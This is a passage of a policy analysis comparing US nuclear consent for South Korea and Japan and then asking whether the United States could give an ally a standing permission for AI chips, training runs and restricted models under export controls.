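According to *An Analysis of Constraints on Pyroprocessing Technology Development in ROK* (2023), a South Korean paper, the Bush administration did not regard pyroprocessing as reprocessing, but the Obama administration did. The classification mattered because the consent requirement applies to reprocessing. Even transferring American technology for joint research needed its own approval, and the Department of Energy processed the transfer as a subsequent arrangement in 2013.

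The 2015 agreement allowed South Korea to carry out the first stage, the conversion from oxide to metal, which separates no plutonium, at an existing laboratory. The later stages, in which plutonium is separated from the uranium, still needed American approval. HeraldK therefore overstated the permission when it reported at the time that South Korea could reprocess as long as the plutonium stayed mixed with other elements.

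For those stages, and for enrichment, the agreement created what American officials called pathways. Countryman (2015), in *Testimony of Assistant Secretary Thomas M. Countryman*, explained them to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee:

- A ten-year joint study, which had started in 2011, would examine pyroprocessing and other ways of managing spent fuel.
- A new high-level commission would judge whether each option was technically feasible, economically viable, possible to safeguard and acceptable on non-proliferation grounds.
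- If the results were satisfactory, the two governments could agree in writing on advance consent.
- The Secretary of Energy would have the final say on whether consent would significantly increase the risk of proliferation.

These pathways closely resemble GAO's 1988 proposal to set conditions for Japan first and decide on approval later. The South Korean case shows why Japan had resisted that approach. By 2021 South Korea was no closer to American consent, although no official had refused it. The commission met in April 2016, January 2017 and August 2018, and then stopped meeting. In 2021 the South Korean science ministry reported that the joint study had not established whether pyroprocessing was feasible and that more research was needed.

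Orta blames the delay mainly on a dispute between the American company Westinghouse and Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power over who owned reactor designs, which took up the diplomats' attention. Nuclear Engineering International also points to President Moon Jae-in, who took office in 2017 and wanted to phase out nuclear power. His government had little reason to press for a technology meant to serve a growing nuclear industry. In May 2022 the next president, Yoon Suk Yeol, agreed with President Biden to revive the commission, but it had not met by autumn 2025.

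The agreement runs until November 2035 and then extends automatically once, for five years, unless either side gives two years' notice. *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Proposed Agreement for Cooperation* (Obama, 2015) notes that the governments must begin discussing a further extension after the seventeenth anniversary, in late 2032. Without an early revision, South Korea would have to wait several more years.

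### The case for equal treatment

South Korean officials argued during the talks that letting Japan reprocess while refusing South Korea was a double standard. According to AFP's *S. Korea, US strike new civil nuclear deal* (2015), American officials replied that Japan had accepted highly intrusive safeguards and did not have North Korea on its border.

By 2015, safeguards were a weak reason for treating South Korea differently from Japan, because South Korea had also had the Additional Protocol in force for a decade. The argument about North Korea was stronger, but it did not concern South Korea's own conduct. The difference in bargaining power fits the history better. Japan had a reprocessing plant and an agreement with years left to run, while South Korea had no plant and its old agreement was about to expire.

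Japan built a plant before the United States turned against reprocessing, while South Korea gave up its French plant at American request. This history explains why Japan received better terms, but it hardly justifies the difference. Other governments may conclude that they should build a plant before negotiating.

South Korea also makes three practical arguments, about storage, fuel and exports. Its 26 reactors had produced about 19,110 tonnes of spent fuel by 2024. Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power told the National Assembly in September 2025 that storage at two of its oldest sites, Kori and Hanbit, would be full by the early 2030s. A law passed in February 2025 requires a central interim storage facility by 2050 and a permanent repository by 2060.

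Reprocessing would not relieve South Korea's shortage of storage space in time. A plant the size of Rokkasho, running at its full 800 tonnes a year, would need about 24 years to reprocess the fuel South Korea already has. No country has an industrial pyroprocessing plant of that size, and the process would still leave highly radioactive waste that needs a repository. Japan is also running short of pool space, even with advance consent. Dry casks, which are steel and concrete containers for older fuel, could free space much sooner. Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power has commissioned a design and hopes to have it approved by 2027.

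South Korea's argument about fuel supply has become stronger since Russia invaded Ukraine. The country has no commercial enrichment plant and imports all its enriched uranium. Lee Byung-chul of Kyungnam University put the Russian share of its fuel at more than 30 per cent, while Orta attributes 45 per cent of the enriched uranium imported in 2024 to Russia. Orta's breakdown lists Canada and Australia as large suppliers of enriched uranium, although neither enriches it commercially. The shares may therefore mix different materials or record where the uranium came from. South Korea would be heavily exposed to a Russian cut-off under either estimate.

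A domestic plant would reduce that exposure, but so would buying from other suppliers. In February 2025 Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power signed a ten-year contract with the American company Centrus for enriched uranium from its plant in Ohio. However, the United States also depended on Russian uranium and has little capacity to spare. South Korean advocates can therefore argue that an allied enrichment plant would help both countries.

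The Asan Institute's *U.S.-ROK Civil Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2013) explained that South Korea wanted to offer foreign customers fuel along with reactors, as some competitors did. Russia often sells them together. Offering both would probably help in some markets, but South Korea won its first big order, four reactors for the United Arab Emirates, without an enrichment plant, and later won a project in the Czech Republic, so its need for such a plant to export reactors is easy to exaggerate.

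South Korea has a stronger practical case for enrichment than for reprocessing. It would use enriched uranium in its existing reactors every year, but it has no fast reactors to burn the mixture that pyroprocessing would produce. Japan's experience with Monju, its prototype fast reactor, suggests that they might take a long time to develop.

### The case against consent

South Korea's past conduct, which opponents cite, is mixed. A military-backed dictatorship ran the weapons effort half a century ago. The undeclared experiments continued until 2000, under a democratic government, though there is no evidence that they were part of a weapons programme. The Korea Times editorial *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) was therefore wrong to say that South Korea had consistently complied with safeguards. It argued more convincingly that the country has since accepted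 the strictest inspections and given inspectors more than twenty years to check its programme.

North Korea's nuclear program supports arguments both for and against letting South Korea enrich uranium. South Korean restraint has not persuaded North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons or stop enriching uranium. But South Korea has an unusually strong reason to want a bomb, because it faces a nearby nuclear-armed enemy and depends on an American promise to defend it. An enrichment plant would shorten the time South Korea needed to build one, and North Korea might respond long before anyone could tell what South Korea intended.

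Polls have repeatedly found that most South Koreans favour having their own nuclear weapons, which makes this worry more than theoretical. In January 2023 President Yoon said that the country might build them if the threat grew worse, though his government reaffirmed the Non-Proliferation Treaty a few months later. President Lee Jae Myung has rejected a national arsenal as irresponsible. In June 2026 Eliot Kang, a former State Department assistant secretary for non-proliferation, warned that public support for nuclear weapons complicated the negotiations (Lee, 2026, *Long road ahead for Korea-US nuclear sub cooperation, says ex-US official*).

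A permission that lasts twenty or thirty years has to survive changes of government in both countries. Critics of the Japanese consent made this point in 1988, when Japan's public was firmly against nuclear weapons. The point applies more strongly to South Korea, where a future president could claim a popular mandate for nuclear weapons.

The last American objection is that each further exception makes it harder to refuse the next country. South Korea's government says the United States already set the precedent by making an exception for Japan. Both are right, which is why the argument has lasted so long. The Saudi agreement of 2026 considerably weakened the American side.

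### Support for a process

Lee raised the subject with President Trump in Washington in August 2025. The Korea Daily's *South Korea seeks new nuclear deal with U.S* reported that his government wanted enrichment and reprocessing rights equal to Japan's. The two presidents met again in South Korea on 29 October, and the White House published a joint fact sheet on 13 November.

In the sentence on fuel, quoted by Nuclear Engineering International, the United States "supports the process that will lead to" South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful uses. This support must be consistent with the existing agreement and is "subject to US legal requirements". The MIT Center for International Studies called this a notable departure from past American policy. Earlier administrations had only left the question open. Robert Einhorn, the chief American negotiator of the 2015 agreement, summed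 up their position in 2013 as "not now".

The fact sheet did not grant consent, and it named no plant, amount or date. For enrichment, the 2015 agreement still requires consultation through the high-level commission and a written arrangement. For reprocessing, the Secretary of Energy would have to judge the proliferation risk, and the administration would have to report to Congress under section 131. The phrase "will lead to" is a prediction, and an American official could cite it either to justify speeding up approval or to explain why South Korea must first complete every legal step.

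The presidents also agreed that South Korea could build nuclear-powered submarines, which complicated the civil request. The 2015 agreement forbids any military use of the material it covers. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Supports South Korean Enrichment, Reprocessing* reports that South Korean officers spoke of submarine fuel enriched to less than 20 per cent, the same limit that the agreement sets for civil enrichment. South Korea said it wanted to buy the fuel from the United States, and Kang thought the purchase would need a separate defence agreement. As long as the two requests were linked, opponents could question whether a civil enrichment plant would be used only for civil purposes.

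In January 2026 four Democratic senators wrote to Trump about their concerns. Formal talks opened in Seoul on 2 and 3 June, led by Allison Hooker of the State Department and Vice Foreign Minister Park Yoon-joo. Park (2026), in *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines*, reported that the civil part centred on how much enrichment and reprocessing the United States would approve. People were discussing three legal routes:

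| Route | What it would involve |
|---|---|
| Full revision | A new text, which Congress would review for up to 90 days of session |
| Partial amendment | Changes to particular clauses such as Article 11, also reviewed by Congress |
| Implementing rules | New arrangements under the 2015 text, without reopening it |

The last route is the closest to Japan's Implementing Agreement in form. It would be the quickest, but it could not remove the conditions in the 2015 agreement. If officials used it to grant long-term consent to reprocessing, they would also face GAO's old question of how anyone can judge the risk decades ahead.

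Hooker called the first meeting a success. The next day, the South Korean news agency Newspim (2026) cautioned that many obstacles lay ahead. On 13 July it reported that the working-level talks had run into difficulty and were moving far more slowly than expected.

### The agreement with Saudi Arabia

Nine days later the United States and Saudi Arabia finished signing a nuclear cooperation agreement after more than a decade of talks. Saudi Arabia has no power reactors and has not adopted the Additional Protocol. Its crown prince said in 2018 that the country would seek a nuclear bomb as soon as possible if Iran developed one.

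The Saudi agreement provides for a two-year joint study, after which Saudi Arabia may enrich uranium covered by the agreement if both governments agree in writing. It does not oblige the United States to supply enrichment technology. The Arms Control Association (2026), which opposes the agreement, explains that a plant using American technology could enrich to 5 per cent, and to as much as 20 per cent after another study. Two letters on how to carry out the agreement remain secret. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Saudi Arabia would have to wait ten years before seeking the technology elsewhere if the study came out against enrichment.

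Instead of the Additional Protocol, Saudi Arabia accepted extra inspections, at 24 hours' notice, at the sites where it cooperates with the United States. The Arms Control Association objects that this would help inspectors detect a diversion at a known plant but would not give them the same power to look for a secret plant.

Four days after the signing, The Korea Times argued that if Saudi Arabia could even be considered for enrichment, the United States had no credible reason to hold South Korea back. A translated commentary on Watching America, *Approving Saudi Uranium Enrichment and Imposing Tariffs*, said the decision touched a sensitive issue at a time when South Korea's own talks had stalled and new American tariffs were expected.

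The written terms are more alike than this comparison suggests. Saudi Arabia received a study and the possibility of a later written agreement, as South Korea did in 2015, and neither has consent to enrich. The editorial also blamed restrictions imposed in 1974, though the 2015 agreement had replaced them. South Korea has a stronger complaint about the two countries' prospects. The Saudi study has a two-year timetable and may lead to an American-built plant, while South Korea spent ten years on a joint study without reaching a decision. The United States had also told South Korea that its region was too sensitive, yet it dropped its demand for the Additional Protocol with Saudi Arabia, which had threatened to build a bomb.

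In *The U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is a Test Case*, published by the Korea Economic Institute in Washington, Kim drew a more cautious lesson than the editorial did. She expected the Saudi agreement to draw attention to proliferation and possibly make approval harder for South Korea. She advised South Korea to stress how its record differed from Saudi Arabia's, offer additional safeguards, and build support in Congress. Her advice was sensible, but she also described a South Korean enrichment programme as supporting the submarines, a connection that a request under the civil agreement would have to avoid.

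It was also unclear whether the Saudi agreement would take effect. The day after the announcement, Trump said it depended on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states have recognised Israel, though the text contains no such condition. The administration sent the agreement to Congress on 24 August. In September an official told CNN that it would go forward only if Saudi Arabia joined, according to a report carried by KQ2. Congress has 90 days of continuous session to block the agreement, and long recesses could extend the review beyond late November.

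### Investment, elections and the deadlock

In late October, almost a year after the fact sheet, an American official visiting South Korea called Korean companies almost mandatory partners in expanding nuclear power. Asked about the fuel cycle, the official said enrichment and reprocessing would need further discussions under the 123 agreements, as Park (2026) reports in *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost mandatory'*. The United States was still describing consent as something to negotiate.

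By then the talks had become tied to trade. The deal behind the fact sheet included $350 billion of South Korean investment in the United States, in return for lower tariffs. None of its promises legally depended on the others. But South Korea's National Security Office acknowledged that delays in the investment projects had held up security talks, including those on nuclear cooperation, which had effectively stalled after the June meeting (Ji, *Seoul's deal with Trump now hinges on two powers in Washington*, 8 November 2026). A dispute over Coupang, a US-based online retailer, had added to the friction.

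The Democrats had just won the midterm elections by a wide margin. The four senators who had objected in January were Democrats, so South Korea could no longer rely on Trump's goodwill alone. To revise the agreement, it would need to get the new text past the new Congress. Opponents would still have to overcome a veto to block an agreement that met the usual legal requirements, but they could delay it, attach conditions through other laws or discourage the administration from submitting it.

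Japan obtained American consent mostly by accepting broader American control over nuclear material. South Korea may end up securing it partly by investing in shipyards and factories. Linking consent to investment could speed up a decision, but the investment would not affect whether inspectors would detect a diversion, and a later administration could easily reopen a consent granted for trade reasons.

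### What the disparity has cost

The most measurable harm to the United States has been delay. The Japanese precedent helped to prolong the negotiations of 2010 to 2015, which led to a temporary extension, a joint study and a commission that soon stopped meeting. A decade later, officials were arguing over the same request. South Korea had its own reasons to want fuel plants, so the precedent was never the only obstacle, but it made each refusal look like a judgement about whether South Korea could be trusted.

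Favouring Japan also made it harder for the United States to explain its policy to other allies. The Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing in 2009, but their agreement lets them seek new terms if another state in the region gets better ones. The Arms Control Association warns that the Saudi agreement could lead the Emirates to use that clause. South Korea has no such clause and has had to rely on public argument and bargaining.

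The disparity has brought the United States some benefits too. It avoided a South Korean reprocessing plant for forty years, and by withholding consent it could still offer that consent in wider negotiations. South Korea remained in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, continued to host American troops and worked with American companies on reactors. None of this suggests that resentment seriously damaged the alliance, although it could do more harm if a later government took American refusal as a reason to act alone.

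Resentment has changed the South Korean government's demands more than its actions. An Asan Institute brief recommends rewriting Article 11 on the Japanese model, giving South Korea blanket approval to enrich up to 20 per cent without going through the commission. Lee's government raised the demand for parity with Japan at a presidential summit and set up a team to pursue it. Much of the language is familiar, but these are changes in diplomatic policy.

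South Korea's nuclear fuel programme has been driven by things other than Japan's better terms. The country began developing pyroprocessing in 1997 to deal with its waste, lost interest in expanding nuclear power under President Moon, and pursued enrichment more urgently after the war in Ukraine exposed its dependence on Russia. It would probably want an enrichment plant even if Japan had none. Meanwhile, it has bought American enriched uranium and ordered designs for dry storage, but it has not built any plant that would need the consent it is seeking.

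## Whether an AI power could give one ally a similar standing permission

The United States could give an ally standing permission to buy AI chips, run them in listed data centres and use restricted American models over the internet, without a new licence each time. The permission could not safely include copies of the most capable models, because the United States could not take a copy back. American permissions in AI have been much less durable than Japan's advance consent. The Commerce Department withdrew the broadest one two days before companies had to comply with it.

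### What the United States controls

AI developers make a model through a training run, a very large calculation that can occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The run produces a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model responds. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model. Most users of the leading models never receive the weights and instead send requests to the developer's servers.

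American law is strongest on chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, regulates advanced chips made in the United States and many made abroad with American technology. Buyers in China and certain other countries need a licence. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May that companies based in those countries also need one when they buy chips for use elsewhere. In November BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the list of destinations because of the risk of chips being diverted from there.

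A Japanese company buying chips for its own use in Japan normally needs no licence, so a standing permission for chips would at first give Japan little beyond protection against future controls. The United States had a similar problem with EURATOM in 1982, when it offered to approve reprocessing that did not yet need its consent. To make a chip permission worth much, the United States would first have to restrict its ally or convince it that restrictions were coming.

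Remote use of chips stayed outside the export controls for longer. From 2009, BIS held that renting out computing power was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a client note by the law firm Wiley Rein. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips it could not legally buy, as long as they were in a third country.

The November rule narrowed this gap. A data centre anywhere now needs a licence for its chips if it supplies large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. That is about 760 Nvidia H100 chips.

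### Permissions for chips

The closest American precedent for a standing permission was the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. It required a licence to export advanced chips to almost every country but largely exempted 18 allies, including Japan and South Korea. Companies based in those countries could import chips there without a licence after certifying that they would follow the conditions. They could also apply for a single approval to build data centres elsewhere, provided they kept at least 75 per cent of their controlled computing power in the United States and the 18 allies, and no more than 7 per cent in any other country.

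The exemption was a regulation that the United States could change alone, and the allies had given nothing in return. On 13 May 2025, two days before it was due to take practical effect, the Trump administration announced in a press release that it would withdraw the rule. Kharon, a company that researches trade risks, quotes BIS's complaint that the rule had damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". The rule had caused the same kind of resentment that South Korea felt about Japan's nuclear terms, but on a much larger scale and before the rule was in force.

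BIS did not formally remove the rule until November 2026, and in the meantime companies had to guess which parts still applied. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of GAO, the office that had objected to Japan's advance consent in 1988, in November 2025 whether the press release was itself a "rule". If it was, the administration should have submitted it to Congress.

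Another scheme approves data centres individually. Since October 2024 a foreign data centre has been able to apply to become a validated end user. Once it meets strict physical security and cybersecurity requirements, American exporters can ship to it under one general authorisation, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. This is the American practice most like the lists of plants in Japan's Implementing Agreement. But the approval belongs to a company and its sites, and no treaty protects it. Samsung and SK hynix, two South Korean chipmakers, had the same status for importing American tools until the American government replaced it with annual licences, according to *BIS Export Policy Shift*, an article by the data-centre contractor Introl.

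Under a preliminary agreement of May 2025, the United Arab Emirates could import a quota of 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* reports that a fifth would go to G42, the leading Emirati AI company, and the rest to American companies operating in the country. The chips still needed licences, and AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states, found that progress was slower than expected while the Gulf governments waited for the licences.

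The Emirati case also shows why counting chips is not enough. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) estimated that a Gulf company with more than about 400,000 H100-equivalents within two years would be on course to build data centres on the scale of the leading developers'. G42's share is 200,000 chips over that time. If each chip has the computing power of two H100s, G42 would reach 400,000 H100-equivalents without exceeding its quota.

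### The order of June 2026

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company at first gave only selected organisations access. Japan's three largest banks wanted to use it to strengthen their defences. They met the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, in Tokyo on 12 May, and the American side indicated that it would consider their request favourably, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. Japan's finance minister said that they included the Japanese government and several financial institutions, according to Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access*.

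Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreigner use two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not quickly separate foreigners from Americans, so it switched both models off for everyone. It is unclear whether Japan also lost the earlier version of Mythos.

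On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, exempted organisations named in an annex to a second letter, along with their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the exemption as stating that "a license will no longer be required" for the listed entities for Mythos 5. This was, in form, a small standing permission, but the approved organisations were American operators and defenders of critical infrastructure, so it did not cover allies. The department then relaxed the controls, and Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 on 1 July (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

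The order had a doubtful legal basis. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, described the order as new because the Commerce Department had never treated a model itself as a controlled item or remote access to one as an export. The order relied partly on provisions about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, yet it applied to foreigners of every nationality. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought BIS lacked it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

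The decision was also easy to make. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed it and did not have to. By contrast, the United States can suspend Japan's reprocessing consent only after consultation and a decision at the highest levels.

*US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (2026), a summary of a Politico report, describes European frustration at the changes in American policy and at having to wait for access that Britain and a few others had received earlier. Japan was better placed than most allies, but it had access because a company decided to grant it, with encouragement from an American minister. Neither the company nor the United States had promised Japan long-term access.

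### Proposals that borrow from nuclear policy

Several authors have adapted nuclear institutions to AI, but mostly the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international agency to monitor national rules on the most capable models. States without certified rules could not import advanced chips. The paper also suggests that the United States and its allies carry out the largest training runs as a joint project.

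*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the size of training runs, ban dangerous research, and check compliance by tracking chips and their use. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends treating advanced chips somewhat like the uranium and plutonium in weapons. *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace* examines the American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civil nuclear technology, and concludes that AI agreements might do better to focus on what models can do.

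None of these works proposes giving one ally advance consent, so the comparison with Japan's agreement is reasoning from the nuclear case.

### Whether obligations can follow chips and models

Export rules follow a chip after its first sale, much as American consent rights follow nuclear fuel. Under the November rule, a data centre whose chips were imported for a permitted purpose needs a licence if it later supplies a large Chinese customer, even if its owner took no part in the import.

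BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* also brought certain models trained abroad on American-controlled chips under American jurisdiction, much as section 123 covers plutonium "produced through the use of" American material. BIS dropped the control on model weights in November 2026, so an agreement with an ally would have to re-establish jurisdiction over models trained on those chips.

Even then, the link would be weaker than in the nuclear case. When a utility mixes fuel from several suppliers, officials can assign a share of the plutonium to the American account. If a developer did 70 per cent of a model's training on American chips, officials could not assign 70 per cent of the model to that account, so the agreement would have to cover the whole model or none of it.

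Developers can also train a second model on the first one's answers, a technique called distillation, which has no equivalent in plutonium reprocessing. The second model may have much of the first one's ability, although it contains none of the original weights and may have been trained on another supplier's chips.

### What would need approval

Reprocessing is a distinct industrial step that officials can approve or refuse. The nearest equivalent in AI is a large training run, which needs many chips and a lot of electricity. Governments can define such a run in advance by the number of operations it uses. The diffusion rule, for example, controlled unpublished weights from runs of more than 10²⁶ operations.

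This threshold measures the computing used to train a model, but the danger depends on what the finished model can do. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability each year, then after five years a training run at the same limit would produce a model that would have needed 32 times as much computing at the start. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges that progress in methods would weaken its limits. Some abilities also appear after training, when developers connect a model to other software or let it spend longer on each problem.

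Authors who prefer to regulate abilities propose "if-then commitments", under which development continues unless tests show that a model has reached an agreed level of dangerous ability. This addresses the real concern more directly, but the tests come after at least part of the training, when the weights already exist. The nuclear equivalent would be for officials to decide whether to permit reprocessing after the plant had separated the plutonium.

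GAO complained in 1988 that nobody could judge the risk from Rokkasho before it had a design. The risk from an AI model is even harder to judge in advance, because a developer can describe the data centre and the size of the training run in detail and still not know what the model will be able to do.

### Listed data centres and what inspectors could check

A large data centre is almost as easy to list as a reprocessing plant because it stays in one place, takes a long time to build and draws a lot of electricity. But someone on another continent can use it, so the list would need to include major users as well as sites. Developers can also spread work over several sites, which the November rule addresses by adding together the computing power of data centres that operate as a single system.

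Inspectors would find chips easier to account for than plutonium, because chips are separate objects with serial numbers. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that chips could also report their location, carry seals that reveal tampering, and stop working unless their digital authorisation is renewed periodically. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) develops the idea of building checks into the hardware. Its argument depends on AI proving about as powerful and dangerous as nuclear technology, and it predicts that governments will adopt such a scheme only if they come to believe AI is that powerful and dangerous.

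Checking what the chips are doing is harder. The same chips can process bank customers' questions in the morning and train a model in the afternoon. Records of electricity use and network traffic could help to distinguish the two, but detailed checks might expose trade secrets or private data. No agency has a role in AI comparable to that of the IAEA, which has inspectors, established methods and the backing of a treaty.

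A supplier government can impose some checks on users through licence conditions. In January 2026 a rule in the Federal Register on chip sales to China required buyers to screen their customers and prevent unauthorised remote use. It also limited shipments of each product to China and Macau to half the volume sold for use in the United States. However, a company's promise to screen its customers is much weaker than an inspection.

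### How quickly access could end

For an American official worried about misuse, remote access to a model is much easier to suspend than Japan's reprocessing consent. The June order showed that a developer can stop remote use within hours. If the United States suspended its consent to reprocessing, Japan would have to shut its own plants, and the separated plutonium would stay where it was.

Chips already in an ally's data centre are closer to the nuclear case. In May 2026, BIS told operators that its guidance did not require them to stop using chips they already had. In November, it gave data centres serving large Chinese customers 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". This threatens their future purchases, but the installed chips could keep running. If chips needed regular authorisation to keep running, the United States could switch off installed ones too, but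 many allies would hesitate to build essential services on hardware that a foreign government could disable.

Copied model weights are the hardest thing to recover from an ally. The ally would have to delete every copy, and the United States could not confirm that it had done so. By contrast, Japan has 9.9 tonnes of plutonium at known sites that inspectors can visit.

### A hypothetical agreement with Japan

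The two governments could give Japan as much certainty as is possible with AI by combining permission for chips, training and restricted models in an agreement that Congress would review once, as it did with the nuclear agreement in 1988.

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Length | Ten years, with a joint review every two years |
| Chips | Up to 400,000 H100-equivalents at three listed data centres, free of any later American licence requirement |
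| Training | Runs of up to 10²⁷ operations at those sites without asking; larger ones need separate approval |
| American models | Remote use of restricted models by listed ministries, banks and utilities for cyber defence; the weights stay on the developer's servers |
| New sites and users | Japan sends a notice once both governments have agreed on security; it takes effect after 30 days even if the United States does not reply |
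| Other countries | No access for foreign companies above an agreed amount without both governments' consent |
| Checks | Chip counts, location reports, records of large jobs, and inspections at short notice by a joint team |
| Emergency suspension | Up to 14 days by the Commerce Secretary; after that, only after consultation and by the President |

The automatic listing would close a gap in the 1988 agreement, under which the United States could delay a new plant by failing to respond. The 14-day limit would let officials act quickly but keep a single department from imposing an open-ended order on Japan. The June order would have reached the limit on 26 June.

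An H100 working at about 40 per cent of its maximum speed performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so all 400,000 together would reach the training limit of 10²⁷ operations in about 72 days. Japan could therefore carry out several permitted runs a year and still use the chips for other work.

Inspectors should check how the chips are used as well as count them. On the same figures, a thief who took 1 per cent of the chips would have 4,000 and would need about twenty years to complete a run of that size. An operator who secretly used 20 per cent of the chips for a forbidden project could do as many operations in about a year with every chip still in its place, so a count alone would miss the more serious violation. The agreement would also need to treat successive runs on the same model as one, or a developer could stop just below the limit and then continue under another name.

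Leonard Weiss's formula for plutonium, warning time equals conversion time minus detection time, also applies to AI. If a hidden training run takes 365 days and inspectors discover it after 90, the United States has 275 days to respond, although a partly trained model might be useful sooner. If someone copies finished weights and the developer notices a week later, the conversion time is almost zero and the warning time is minus seven days. This lack of warning is the main reason for keeping restricted American weights out of the agreement.

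Suppose the joint team finds in the third year that a Japanese operator has rented 2,000 H100-equivalents to a company based in China. That is about 32 million units of processing performance, well above the November threshold, though only half a per cent of the permitted chips. The Commerce Secretary could suspend new chip shipments to that site for 14 days while Japan cut off the customer. The banks would keep their access to American models, because the breach did not involve them. If the team instead found that a listed ministry was using a restricted model to break into foreign networks, the developer could end that ministry's access the same day.

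### Where the agreement would fail

The agreement would give the United States little control over models that Japanese developers trained themselves. If such a model turned out to be dangerous, the United States could stop supplying chips and cut off access to its own models, but Japan would keep the weights. Japan might also publish them, after which no government could control their spread. The United States could demand a right of consent over publishing or transferring such models, but Japan would then have to accept foreign control over its own software, which it does not accept now.

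Another weakness is that permission does not guarantee supply. Japan's 1988 consent covered fuel its utilities already owned, and the utilities had plants or contractors to reprocess it. Japan can use a remote American model only as long as the developer offers it. The developer might withdraw the model for commercial reasons or replace it with one not named in the agreement. The United States could promise not to forbid the service, but it would need new powers or a separate contract to promise that the service would continue.

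AI also has no equivalent of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Japan would breach by diverting plutonium to a weapon, regardless of the terms of its agreement with the United States. An AI power and its ally would have to define the forbidden uses themselves, and they might disagree about espionage or military planning, which allies also do for each other.

American law has no established procedure for making such a promise either. For nuclear agreements, the Atomic Energy Act specifies the required contents. Kerr and Nikitin explain that the President must also send Congress a public assessment of the proliferation risk, and the State Department must provide a classified annex prepared in consultation with the Director of National Intelligence. Congress could pass a similar law for AI. Without one, the administration could write the exemption into export regulations, but its successor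 could remove it as easily as the Trump administration abandoned the diffusion rule.

Congress would also have to decide how much to approve in advance. It could set conditions at the start and require officials to approve each new generation of models separately, as GAO suggested for Rokkasho. Separate approvals could stall, as South Korea's requests did when the commission that was supposed to consider them stopped meeting. Automatic approval after a deadline would prevent such delays, but it would let some models through only because officials had not finished testing them.

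### Reasons for and against

American supporters would want the ally's data centres to keep using American technology. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* describes this motive in the Gulf, where the deals also directed local capital towards American AI interests. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research group, warned in a press release that allies were increasingly interested in computing power from other countries. Its fellow Janet Egan argued for combining protection of the most advanced technology with "trusted partnerships" (CNAS, 2025). A long-term promise might persuade a Japanese utility or bank to choose an American supplier, and the security conditions would apply to everything built under it.

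Shared defence is a stronger reason in Japan's case. If a Japanese bank can find and repair flaws before an attacker does, American banks that deal with it are safer too. Remote access gives Japan most of this benefit without giving it the model's weights.

Opponents in the United States could answer that Japan already buys American chips without such a promise. The government would give up the freedom to respond to unforeseen AI abilities and get little in return except better inspections. Other allies would ask for the same terms, as South Korea did over reprocessing. An American company might also object to helping a foreign competitor train models of similar quality.

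American officials might prefer to offer cloud services run by American companies. IFP, a research group in Washington, recommends this for countries that are not close allies, because cloud services are faster to set up, more secure and harder for customers to leave than hardware alone. An ally might see the difficulty of leaving as a reason to build its own data centres.

Japan's strongest reason to accept would be the June order. A company that relied on Fable 5 lost it for more than two weeks because of a dispute it had no part in. Limits on suspension would make American models safer for hospitals, power companies and banks to use. The agreement would also protect data centre investors from a sudden licence requirement, much as the 1988 consent protected the companies investing in Rokkasho.

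But Japan would accept inspections and a limit on its training runs in exchange for a freedom it largely has already. In 1988 it accepted broader American rights because the United States had shown at Tokai that it could delay a finished reprocessing plant. The United States has done nothing comparable with Japan's chips. For now Japan might reasonably want an agreement that covers only restricted models, while it develops its own models and keeps other suppliers as an option.

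That narrower agreement is the most workable. The United States can describe the users and the service precisely, keep the weights, and stop misuse quickly. Japan gets protection where it most clearly needs it. Adding chips and large training runs would introduce most of the inspection and foresight problems, with less benefit to either side.

### Capability that is useful now and soon out of date

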